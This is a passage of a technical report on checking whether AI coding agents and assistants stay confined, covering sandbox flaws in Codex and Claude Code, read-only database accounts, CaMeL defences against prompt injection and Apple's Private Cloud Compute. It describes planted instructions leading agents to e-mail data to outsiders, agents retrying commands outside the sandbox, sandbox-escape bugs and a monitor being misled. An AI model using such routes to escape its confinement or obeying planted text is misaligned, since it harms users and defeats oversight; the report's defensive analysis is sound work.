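The developer's text editor can still change the same file, because the editor's process has the normal view of the disk. On macOS, Seatbelt attaches a set of rules to the agent's process instead of changing its view of the disk, and a blocked write usually fails with the error "Operation not permitted".

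A Linux process inherits the namespaces and seccomp filter of the process that started it. If a test runner launches a compiler, which launches a script, the disk is still read-only for the script. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists Git, package managers and test runners among the programs that inherit the boundary. Inheritance matters because most development commands start other programs, and a filter that checks only the command line cannot determine what those programs will do. Anthropic notes that the kernel's boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

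Programs that were already running outside the sandbox don't inherit its restrictions. If a command inside the sandbox can send a request to such a program, the program may carry out the write with its own permissions. For example, Anthropic warns that access to the control socket of Docker, a program that manages containers, effectively gives access to the whole machine.

The sandbox also has to start. If a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, though the owner can set it to exit instead. It may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, sometimes without asking, unless the owner disables this. Codex's permission profiles are stricter about this, and Codex refuses to run a command under a policy that the system cannot enforce. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows a configuration from the company's own use in which administrators allow only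 the two sandboxed modes, so employees cannot select the unsandboxed one.

### Where the boundary was wider than documented

Even a sandbox that starts correctly can enforce the wrong boundary. Versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 of Codex's command-line program should have limited writes to the folder where the user started the session. According to *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, they could instead allow writes to a folder chosen by the model. The block on network access still worked. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.39.0, which derives the boundary from the user's starting folder, and in version 0.4.12 of its extension for code editors.

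Before version 2.1.2, Claude Code's sandbox failed to protect one of the program's settings files if the file did not exist at startup, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The flaw was serious because settings can make Claude Code run commands outside the sandbox.

*CVE-2026-39861*, an advisory from Croatia's national computer emergency team (CERT.hr), describes a flaw in Claude Code before version 2.1.64. Neither sandboxed commands nor the unsandboxed part of Claude Code could write outside the project folder alone, but together they could. The failed assumption was that two separately confined parts would stay confined when they worked on the same files. Updating to version 2.1.64 or later removes the flaw.

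In each of these cases, a user could have had the sandbox switched on with sensible settings, so reading the configuration would not have revealed the problem.

### Checking from outside the agent

Codex and Claude Code can both display the folders they treat as writable. This list helps an owner find a mistaken setting, but it comes from the software being checked. Better evidence comes from the kernel, the files or the service that the agent uses.

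On Linux, the owner can inspect a process from a second terminal. For each process, the kernel lists the mounts it sees, marks each mount as read-only or writable, and shows whether a seccomp filter applies to it. The owner has to inspect a command that the agent has started, because the agent's main process may be outside the sandbox. Most commands finish too quickly for this, so it helps to have the agent run one that waits. The result applies only to that process at that moment, and the next command may run outside the sandbox after an approval or a retry.

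Attempting a harmless write that should be blocked tests the limit more directly. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create an empty file in the user's home directory. If the file appears and the home directory isn't a permitted folder, the sandbox is not working. Claude has to run the command, because commands that users type into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox. Users should also decline any request to retry. OpenAI provides a command that runs any program under Codex's sandbox without involving the model, but users have to make sure the test uses the same settings as the real session.

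A missing file is not enough to show that the kernel refused the write, because the agent may never have tried, or the user's account may have lacked permission to write there. The owner should therefore pick a location where the same command succeeds outside the sandbox, and look for the error in the command's raw output instead of the model's summary.

A passed test covers only the path tested. In Claude Code, a refused shell command doesn't show whether the editing tools or an MCP server are restricted, so each needs its own test. Even a test of the right path can miss a flaw that appears only in certain conditions. The Codex flaw arose when the model supplied a different folder, and a test of Claude Code's settings file would have passed on any machine where the file already existed. New versions can also change what is restricted, so the tests are worth repeating after an update.

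Comparing file hashes can catch a write made by a route that nobody thought to test. Before the session, the owner hashes every file in the project and stores the list where the agent cannot change it. Hashing the files again afterwards reveals any that were changed, added or deleted. Matching lists show that the files ended up as they began, but they don't prove that the agent was in read-only mode, because an agent with full write access may have left the files alone. The comparison also misses changes to files outside the project and changes reversed before the second set of hashes. It can also raise false alarms, since Claude Code's Linux sandbox creates temporary empty files at some settings paths, and these can remain if a session ends abruptly. OpenAI recommends committing all work to Git before handing a task to Codex, which gives developers a simple version of this check, although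 Git doesn't normally report changes to ignored files.

Logs can show attempted writes as well as successful ones. Codex can send records of its sandbox policy, approval decisions and tool results to a collector chosen by the owner, although this is off by default. These records come from Codex, so they would not include a change made by another program. A database or storage service can keep its own log of the requests it receives. That log is more independent, but it includes only the event types the owner has switched on. It also cannot distinguish the agent's requests from those of other programs that share its account, and it is poor evidence if the agent can edit it.

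### A read-only credential for a database

Suppose a company wants Claude Code to find out why some customers' bills are wrong, and the bills are in a PostgreSQL database on another machine. A sandbox on the developer's laptop can allow or block the connection to that database, but it can't make the database read-only, because the server writes to its own disk. The server has to enforce the limit, and the owner can set this up and check it as follows.

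1. The owner creates an account called `agent_reader`, without administrator rights, and grants it only the right to read rows from the tables it needs.
2. The owner makes the server log every statement from this account.
3. From their own terminal, the owner logs in as `agent_reader` and sends `UPDATE customers SET name = name WHERE false`. This statement would change no rows even if it ran, but the server checks the account's rights first and replies "permission denied". From an administrator's account, the same statement succeeds and reports zero changed rows. The missing right must therefore have caused the refusal.
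4. The owner confirms that the refused statement is in the log, then gives the agent the password for `agent_reader` and no other.
5. After the session, the owner reads the log for attempted changes.

The server applies these rights to every statement on the connection, regardless of the agent's prompt or mode. Replit's code freeze was not enforced by any comparable control. PostgreSQL also has a setting that makes sessions read-only by default, but any session can switch it off, so it is little stronger than an instruction.

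An agent's database account may still be able to make other changes even if one update is refused. For example, PostgreSQL versions before 15 let every account create tables in the default schema unless the owner revoked that right. A stored function that runs with its author's rights may also write on behalf of an account that can only read. The owner should review all of the account's rights, including those it has by default. Hashing the tables before and after a test helps only on a private copy, because customers and staff keep changing a live database.

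The agent might also find a password that gives it more access. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost any file on the computer, including credential files, so the owner has to list the files to block. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex, warns that documented limits on reading may not work. As of April 2026, Duke had found that Codex could read nearly anything on a user's computer regardless of its configuration. It is safer to keep the administrator's password off the computer.

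Connecting to the database can also weaken the protection of local files. Most database programs cannot connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox because they ignore the relay that carries the sandbox's network traffic. Anthropic's solution is to run the script that connects outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access. Claude can edit that script if it is in the project folder, so Anthropic advises users to review it whenever Claude Code asks for permission to run it. With `agent_reader`, the script cannot alter the bills, but it could still delete the developer's files.

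## CaMeL and capability-based limits on agents

Claude Code's database script runs with all of its user's rights, although it needs only one connection. In a capability system, the script would start with no access and receive only that connection.

### Handles instead of names

The idea dates from 1966, when computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed giving each computation on a shared machine a list of capabilities, to keep one person's computation away from another's data. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a block of stored data, and specified whether the computation could read it, write to it or run it as a program. The computation referred to objects by their position in the list, so it could not refer to anything that wasn't listed.

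Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident that convinced him that capabilities were necessary. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The operating system let a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) write in its own folder, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the output replaced the billing records.

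It was hard to find a check that would have prevented this. A rule against writing to that folder would have blocked some legitimate requests, and a rule protecting the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and its user's rights, with no way to keep them apart. In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the user passes it another for the output file. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no capability for that file and so cannot pass one to the compiler.

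An AI agent that reads e-mail or web pages is in a similar position to the compiler. It acts with its user's rights, but strangers write some of the text it works from. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in such text, hoping the agent will carry it out. *AGENTCAP* (2026) points out that the attacker doesn't have to get past any authorisation check, because ordinary agents do not separate proposing an action from authorising it.

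### Capsicum, WebAssembly and seL4

Capsicum adds capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. A program first opens what it needs and then enters capability mode, where it can no longer look up arbitrary files by name. It can use only the file descriptors (numbered handles for open files and connections) that it already holds or that another process gives it. The program can also restrict a descriptor so that it permits reading but not writing. FreeBSD's manual page *CAPSICUM(4)* states that child processes inherit the mode and that a process cannot leave it. PostgreSQL's read-only setting is much weaker because any session can switch it off. Programmers usually have to adapt their software to use Capsicum. In *Capsicum*, Watson, Anderson and colleagues adapted several FreeBSD utilities and Google's Chromium browser.

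WebAssembly programs reach files and the network through the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), which has no ambient authority. According to WASI's *Security* page, a program starts with no access to the outside world and can perform only the operations its host has granted.

These limits depend on the code that enforces them. The strongest evidence that any such code is correct comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel that controls access through capabilities. Its developers have proved, with machine-checked proofs, that the kernel's C code does what its specification states and nothing more. For some configurations, they have also proved that the compiled program matches the C code, and that an application cannot modify data without authorisation or learn another application's information without explicit permission. Of everything proved about the systems described here, the result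 about modification is closest to a mathematical guarantee that "nothing is changed".

The guarantee applies only if the system is set up correctly. For example, an administrator who gives one component write access to another removes the isolation between them. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists further conditions. The hardware, about 340 lines of hand-written assembly and 1,200 lines of boot code must all work as the model predicts. Devices that access memory directly must not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing side channels.

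In more than 15 years, nobody has found a functional defect in seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. People have found defects in configurations that the proofs do not cover, and small ones in the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. A verifier who relies on seL4 should first check whether the machine runs a verified configuration.

### How CaMeL handles a request

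An assistant that manages e-mail needs one capability to read the inbox and another to send messages. With both, it can forward the inbox to a stranger, and the kernel cannot distinguish that message from one the user wanted. A useful restriction must depend on where the message's contents and the recipient's address came from.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", as a defense against prompt injection in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a design Willison proposed two years earlier, in which one language model plans and another reads untrusted text. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on the problem.

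Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example that is short enough to follow in full. A user asks an assistant to find Bob's e-mail address in a chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3 pm. A language model called the planner receives the request and a description of the tools, but none of the messages in the channel. It writes a small program, which in simplified form looks like this:

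```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = extract("Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3 pm")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs the program.

1. It fetches the messages and attaches a label to them that records their source and who may read them.
2. It gives the messages to the quarantined model, a language model without tools, which must return an e-mail address. The interpreter stores the answer as `address` and labels it as derived from the channel.
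3. Before sending anything, it calls a policy. This is a Python function that receives the name of the tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.
4. If the answer is "allow", the interpreter sends the message.

Suppose a stranger posts an instruction in the channel to send the channel's whole history to an outside address. The quarantined model reads the instruction but has no tool to carry it out. The planner never reads it, so the program stays the same. The stranger can still influence the value of `address`, for example by posting a false address for Bob. To prevent that, the operator needs a policy that blocks messages to any address that comes from an untrusted source.

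The same policy also blocks the message when the address is correct. Bob's real address comes from the same channel and carries the same label as a false one, so the interpreter treats them the same way. The user would have to supply the address or approve the message.

The CaMeL paper calls the labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they grant no rights by themselves. Each label describes a piece of data, and the policy decides what the program may do with data that carries it.

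### What the protection costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks, such as banking or booking travel, while some of the data they read contains planted instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reran CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but when there was no attack CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks, compared with 59 for the competing system. That system's developers had to adapt CaMeL's released code to run the comparison, which may have affected CaMeL's score.

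Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, separated the effect of the policies from that of splitting the work between two models. They ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with policy checks on and off, and repeated them with nine attacks. Some of the attacked runs did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
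|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The split between planner and quarantined model provided most of the protection. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never include. The policies stopped only a handful of attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. They still matter because a restriction must hold in every case, and the split alone can fail badly. One task required the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly. The planner wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file specified, which gave the file's author the control that the split was meant to prevent. With the policies on, no attack of this kind succeeded.

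Other systems with similar policies also complete fewer tasks when those policies are in force. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks without its policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's designers observed that many of the tasks require data to move in ways that no secure policy would allow. A careful operator would therefore not want an agent to do some of the lost tasks unsupervised.

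CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, for the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an undefended agent. The test used a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the ratios may differ for newer models.

### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one agent passes work to others, as many commercial systems now do. In the test, a coordinating agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. All three agents ran under CaMeL, with no policies configured. The notification agent's planner treated the whole request as the user's instructions, including text from the database. An instruction planted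 in the database led the notification agent to e-mail the applicants' data to an outside address as well.

Each agent had followed its own rules, but the untrusted text lost its label when it passed from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so the receiving planner reads only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The flaw is more serious for a verifier than the 0.2% average suggests, because checking agents one at a time cannot confirm a restriction on the group.

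Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to restrict because they normally look at the screen after every step, while CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program before seeing anything. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner prepared branches for many possible situations, such as a cookie notice covering the page. Its plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

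An attacker could not add steps to these plans but could influence which prepared branches ran. A fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, for example, could lead the agent to another website. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure and asking a second model to check the result. They regard any such defence as probabilistic.

The usual policies don't help much here either. A tool called `delete_file` has a fixed meaning, but a click at certain coordinates might open a file or delete it, depending on what is on the screen. For an agent that works by clicking, "nothing is changed" is easier to enforce through its account's permissions, as with the `agent_reader` database account.

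### What a verifier can read and test

CaMeL moves the restriction from the model into ordinary code. A policy for a read-only assistant can be a single rule that denies every tool that writes. A verifier can read the rule and inspect what each tool does, then give CaMeL's interpreter a hand-written program that tries to delete a test file and check whether the interpreter denies the call. No language model takes part in this test, so it gives the same result each time and doesn't depend on how a question is phrased.

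The policy receives only the requested call, its arguments and their labels. Mistaken beliefs in the planner's reasoning therefore have no effect on its decision, and neither do explanations of the kind that misled Anthropic's monitor in the Mythos 5 incident.

Nikolaou and colleagues go further by checking the planner's program before any of it runs. Their extension, CaMeLoT, turns the program into a diagram of all the states that it could pass through. A tool called a model checker then tests the diagram against rules such as

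`AG(call_send_direct_msg -> recipient_trusted)`

where AG means "in every state on every path". The rule requires every direct message to go to a trusted recipient, whichever branches the program takes. If the checker finds a path that breaks the rule, it returns that path as a counterexample, and the planner can try to write a better program. CaMeLoT simplifies loops by assuming that they might run any number of times, and it therefore blocks some safe programs. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular document, still have to wait until the program runs.

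CaMeL is much less useful for confirming that "nothing is recorded". Its policies can restrict where an agent sends a user's data, but they apply only to the agent's tool calls. The interpreter holds every message and address in memory, and the operator could copy them to a log without a tool call, so a promise about the operator's own records needs other evidence.

### Wrong labels, indirect leaks and tired users

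The protection a policy gives depends on its wording and the labels it receives. If an operator forgets to cover a new tool or marks a public web page as trusted, the interpreter will enforce the mistake. *AGENTCAP* includes an analyser that looks for policies that permit too much or too little before anyone uses them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends writing the planner's programs in a simpler language built for security instead of Python, because features of Python make it hard to analyse how information moves through the programs.

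The interpreter can also get labels wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer piece of text. They also found that information can leak without being copied. Suppose a program changes a public variable only if an account balance is low. Anyone who sees that the variable is unchanged learns that the balance is high. CaMeL updates the label only when the variable changes, so the unchanged variable still counts as public. CaMeL also runs retries outside the part of the system that tracks labels, and whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal something about a secret.

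Garby and colleagues addressed these problems by designing a small programming language, LLMbda, and using the proof checker Lean to prove that it has a property called noninterference. Roughly, this means that secret inputs cannot influence a result labelled public, and untrusted inputs cannot influence a value labelled trusted, except by making the program stop. The proof covers the interpreter that actually calls the language model. A program can override a label only with an explicit command, which a reviewer can search for. Their agent completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on.

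Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on this agent succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to make whatever payment a file described, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent overrode the label on the file's contents, as the task required. No system of labels can prevent such attacks, because the user asked the agent to trust the file.

When a policy blocks a legitimate action, the assistant can ask the user to confirm it, as TypeGuard's designers suggest. The restriction then depends partly on the user's attention. Under policies as strict as those in the banking tests, an assistant might need approval for much of its work, and people who see many harmless requests are likely to start approving them without reading. A verifier should therefore find out which denials a user can override, as with the approval policies in Codex.

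### Bugs in the runtime

The software that enforces capabilities can have ordinary bugs. Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly code, lets its host mark files as read-only. According to OSV's *Wasmtime* (2026), a security advisory from July, some file operations checked the folder's permissions but not the file's, so a program with read-only access to a file could overwrite it. Versions 24.0.11, 36.0.12, 45.0.3 and 46.0.1 contain the fix. As with the flaws in the Codex and Claude Code sandboxes, reading the settings would not have revealed the problem.

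AI tools are now finding such errors quickly. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) announced fixes for 12 security problems, 11 of which the Wasmtime team had found with language models in three weeks. That was three times the number of advisories for all of 2025. One critical flaw was in a part of the compiler that researchers had formally verified, but the developers had later changed the code without updating the mathematical model. The updated model detects the error, and the developers now plan to run the verification on every change. A proof is evidence only about the version it covers, so a verifier needs to know which version is running.

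Users who run CaMeL on their own computer can check the version and run the tests. A customer of a hosted assistant cannot see whether the operator runs the interpreter or has its policies turned on. The operator has a reason to turn the policies off, because the assistant would complete more tasks without them. To rule this out remotely, the customer needs an attestation whose measurement covers the interpreter and its policies, or some other proof that the policy checks ran.

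## Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a hosted AI service in which the customer's device requires an attestation before it sends anything. It handles requests from Apple Intelligence, the AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, when a task is too demanding for the device.

In *Private Cloud Compute* (June 2024), Apple promises to use personal data only to answer the user's request. It also promises that nobody but the user can see the data, not even Apple's staff while the request is running, and that it won't keep the data after the reply, even in logs or for debugging. OpenAI's ordinary deletion promise for ChatGPT was much weaker, since it allowed up to 30 days to delete data.

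Apple gives two examples of how such a promise can be broken unintentionally. A new version of a service may add routine logging that captures user data. Or a load balancer, a machine that distributes incoming traffic, may decrypt requests and log thousands of them while engineers are troubleshooting. Outside researchers would have no way to detect either.

### How the design prevents storage

Private Cloud Compute can't use the end-to-end encryption that keeps a messaging company from reading its users' messages, because the model has to read the request. Apple therefore makes requests readable only on its nodes, which are servers with Apple's own chips and a cut-down version of the iPhone's operating system. Load balancers and other supporting machines pass requests along but lack the keys to decrypt them.

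A node deletes a request's data once it has answered. In case any data remains, the node's Secure Enclave (Apple's name for a separate security processor, not a whole protected machine) picks a new random encryption key for the data disk at every restart and never saves the old one, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable. Until the node restarts, deletion depends on the software removing what it should. The node also periodically replaces the areas of memory in which it handles user data.

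Nodes have no general-purpose logging. Only log entries and metrics whose structure Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave a node. Some information about the service's work therefore leaves the node, and whether a metric counts as a record depends on how "record" is defined, as with OpenAI's safety signals.

Apple also left out the tools that administrators normally use to inspect a server, such as remote shells and debuggers. A node runs only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can load more code while the node is running. An engineer dealing with an outage cannot copy user data by accident, because the node has no command for copying it.

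All these limits are in software that Apple writes, and Apple could write a version without them. The user's device therefore has to check which version a node is running.

### How a request reaches a node

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) describes the tokens that a device needs to use the service. The following sequence for a phone combines that description with Apple's account of the node checks.

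1. Apple's identity service confirms that the phone may use Private Cloud Compute and issues a long-lived token. The phone later exchanges this for a batch of one-time tokens.
2. The phone asks for available nodes. A load balancer offers a small selection, knowing which model the phone needs but not who is asking.
3. The phone checks each node's certificate and attested measurement. It rejects any node whose measurement does not match a release in Apple's public transparency log.
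4. The phone encrypts the request to the keys of the nodes that passed, attaches a one-time token and sends everything through a relay. An outside company runs the relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
5. A gateway checks the one-time token. A node then decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token inside it and returns an answer.

The tokens show that a phone is entitled to the service without showing whose phone it is, because Apple signs them without seeing them. This technique is called a blind signature. In simplified form, the phone chooses a token *t* and a random number *r*, and sends Apple *t·r^e* mod *N*, where *N* and *e* are Apple's public key. Apple applies its private key *d*:

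(*t·r^e*)^*d* = *t^d·r* (mod *N*)

The phone divides the result by *r* to get *t^d*, a valid signature on *t*. Apple never saw *t* during signing, so when the token comes back, Apple cannot tell which phone it signed the token for.

Anonymity also protects against an attacker who has taken over a single node and wants a particular person's data. The attacker would have to steer that person's requests to the compromised node, but requests reach the load balancer without identifying their sender. An attacker would need to control both the outside relay and Apple's load balancer to steer requests by internet address. Each phone encrypts its request to only a few nodes, so one compromised node could read only a small portion of traffic. The text of a request may still identify its author, but only to the node that decrypts it.

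The phone's check accepts any release in the log. If a court ordered Apple to keep users' requests, as one ordered OpenAI to do, Apple could add a release that stores them to the log, and phones would accept it. Protection against this depends on people who examine new entries. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first, so a release that kept records could run for weeks before any outsider could inspect it.

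### What outsiders can inspect

Apple opened the system to researchers in October 2024. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the material available to them. Anyone can download the binaries (the compiled programs) of each release and compare them with the log. Apple also publishes source code for some components, including the program that filters a node's logs and the programs that create and check attestations, under a licence that limits its use. Apple provides unencrypted binaries for other low-level components, including the security processor's firmware.

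Researchers can also run the node software on a Mac in Apple's Virtual Research Environment, where they can send requests to a demonstration model, and modify and debug the software. Most programs run exactly as they do on a real node, but Apple has adapted the start-up process and the kernel for a virtual machine. Researchers can use this environment to check whether the software stores a request, but not to find out what is connected to a node in one of Apple's data centres.

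Apple pays for reports of serious flaws, and its reward categories cover several ways in which the promise could fail.

| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| A remote attack that runs any chosen code with any chosen rights | $1,000,000 |
| A remote attack that reaches request data outside the protected area | $250,000 |
| Access to request data from a privileged position in the network | $150,000 |
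| Running code that the attestation does not cover | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure through a deployment or configuration error | $50,000 |

Rewards of this size give skilled people a reason to look. An unclaimed reward is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how many people tried or how hard.

Apple's builds are not reproducible, so the published source code is only limited evidence of what the nodes run. Researchers can match a published binary to the transparency log, but they cannot rebuild it from the source, which Apple publishes only in part. If a reviewer finds that the log filter's source code discards every user's text, they still have no direct proof that the filter on the nodes was built from that code.

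To close this gap, researchers have to take the binary apart and work out what it does. This is slower because the binary lacks symbols, the names that programmers give to functions and variables. Running the binary in the research environment helps, but could easily miss code that stores requests on only one day of the year.

### Testing the live service

Dittmar and colleagues examined the real service from the user's side. They worked on a Mac with some security protections switched off, then confirmed their findings on an iPhone that Apple supplies for security research. They used the Notes app to summarise text and watched the messages passing between the device's background programs. They also altered the tokens on their own devices to see which changes the service would accept.

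The researchers found that the devices use the documented protocol, and that one background program both sends the requests and validates the nodes' attestations. This matters because the user's verifier is itself Apple software on an Apple device. However, they tampered with tokens, not attestations, so they did not directly test whether a phone refuses a node with the wrong measurement.

The study also found that users have little control over when the promise applies to them. The device handles some tasks itself and sends others to Private Cloud Compute without telling the user. On the version of macOS tested, proofreading stayed on the device but summarising a text or an e-mail did not, and no setting restricted Apple Intelligence to local models. Users can check their device's transparency records to see which software the cloud was running.

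Dittmar and colleagues tested whether answers from Apple's model depended on earlier requests, which would have suggested that a node was storing user data. They built a chat program that sent its own questions to the model and left out everything from previous exchanges. They sent more than 40,000 requests in total and repeated selected ones between December 2025 and early March 2026. The answers to the repeated requests stayed the same.

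Consistent answers are good evidence that the service does not use one request to shape the answer to another, but much weaker evidence that nothing is stored. An operator could copy every question to an archive that the model never reads, and the answers would be just as consistent.

The token tests turned up several differences between the service and its documentation:

- The service accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times before rejecting it.
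- Apple's documentation states that the service checks whether a one-time token derives from the long-lived token sent with it. Tokens from two different Macs worked together.
- Apple's published source code contains a check of the signature on the long-lived token. The service accepted tokens with the signature blanked out, so the check appeared to be inactive.

None of this exposed anyone's requests. The tokens mainly keep unauthorised users out, and a request still needed a valid one-time token. But the missing signature check matters for verification, because a careful reader of the source code would have concluded that the check took place, and only a test of the live service showed that it didn't. If Apple's builds were reproducible, researchers could at least have determined whether the nodes ran different code or the same code with the check switched off.

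Apple derives each one-time token from the long-lived token and a value called a salt. Anyone who holds both tokens and the salt can link requests to each other, which weakens the privacy that blind signatures provide. Apple limits this risk by giving all three only to the node that processes the request, so the protection again depends on the node's software.

Dittmar and colleagues reported their findings to Apple before publication. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

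### A flaw in the start-up software

A more serious failure came from the software that prepares a node for work. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how Drinor, a researcher at the security company, found it using Apple's research environment. When a node starts, a program with full administrative rights downloads and unpacks other software. The program did not check that the paths of the unpacked files stayed inside the intended folder. Apple's published source code contained a function for validating the configuration of these packages, but the function was empty.

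An attacker could exploit the missing check to write files elsewhere on the node. In the research environment, Drinor redirected the node's telemetry (operational data about the node and the requests it handles) to an outside server. This undermined the promise that only approved logs leave the machine. Apple awarded $150,000 for the report.

According to Apple's description of the flaw CVE-2026-20685, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an attacker in a privileged network position "may be able to leak sensitive ...". INCIBE lists the severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10. Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3 by improving path validation. The copy of the official record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists all earlier releases as affected.

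The attacker needs a privileged network position, so an attack by a random stranger is unlikely. But the operator's staff, or someone who has broken into its data centres, may have such a position.

Attestation did not reveal the problem. The vulnerable releases were genuine Apple software, so a phone that found one in the log would have accepted it. Apple describes its attestation as covering all the code on a node. But Drinor changed the node's behaviour by writing files during start-up, and an attestation that covers only code would be the same before and after such a change. The designers have to measure every settings file that can alter where data goes, or prevent anyone from changing it.

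The case also shows the value of opening the system to researchers. Drinor could run the node software without asking Apple's permission for each test, and Apple then repaired a flaw that its internal reviews had missed. Outsiders would have found the flaw much harder to detect if Apple had published nothing about the service.

### Who certifies the hardware

A phone accepts a node's attestation because Apple has certified the node's key. On the original nodes, Apple designs the chip, writes the software, certifies the keys and keeps the transparency log. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's assessment that praises much of the design, warns that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. If Apple certified a key for a machine that imitated a node, phones would have no technical way to detect it.

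Apple tries to prevent this when it prepares each server, a process it calls provisioning. At the factory, it takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing the server and activating a switch that detects tampering. It inspects the server again at the data centre, where several Apple teams compare data from independent sources and an outside observer monitors the process. The server receives a certificate only after this second inspection.

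Phones cannot check any of this, so the evidence has to come from people. Apple commissioned an independent examination of its provisioning controls by the accounting firm EY. In its June 2026 SOC 3 report, a standard audit report on a company's internal controls, EY concluded that the controls had worked effectively from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. The controls require members of three separate Apple teams to take part whenever the company issues certificates. Each node must pass five checks, and further controls are designed to detect certificates issued outside the official procedure.

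The audit therefore supports the root of trust, which anyone relying on attestation has to assume. But it leaves out much of what a user would want to know. EY gives no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services. The audit also excludes users' devices and requests that Apple Intelligence passes to ChatGPT. Some nodes are in buildings run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and EY did not examine those companies' physical security. Instead, Apple reviews the three companies' audit reports once a year.

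A SOC 3 report describes only the past. This one is intended for Apple, members of Apple's security research device programme and enterprise customers. Anyone else who reads it, including ordinary users, has to agree not to rely on it. For most people it is at best a sign that somebody outside Apple has looked at the provisioning process.

### The extension to Google Cloud

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that Private Cloud Compute would also run in Google's data centres, for the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and agents that use tools. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the original five requirements still apply: no retention of user data, technical enforcement, no privileged access, no targeting of individual users and verification by outsiders. The hardware is different. Intel processors with TDX isolate virtual machines, NVIDIA graphics processors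 run the models with their own protection switched on, and Google's Titan security chip helps confirm that each machine has started correctly.

Apple does not rely on the enclaves alone to protect against hostile software on the host, partly because of side channels. It includes everything from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application in the trusted computing base, and promises to open all of it to inspection. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google developed open-source software for the host machines so outsiders could examine it. Including the host software gives a verifier more code to check, but the checks then cover software that could otherwise spy on the enclave from outside.

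Inside the system, a dedicated process reads incoming network data before anything else does. The keys covered by the attestation are held in a separate protected virtual machine that is closed to outside input. An attacker who broke into the software that runs the model would therefore not automatically obtain those keys.

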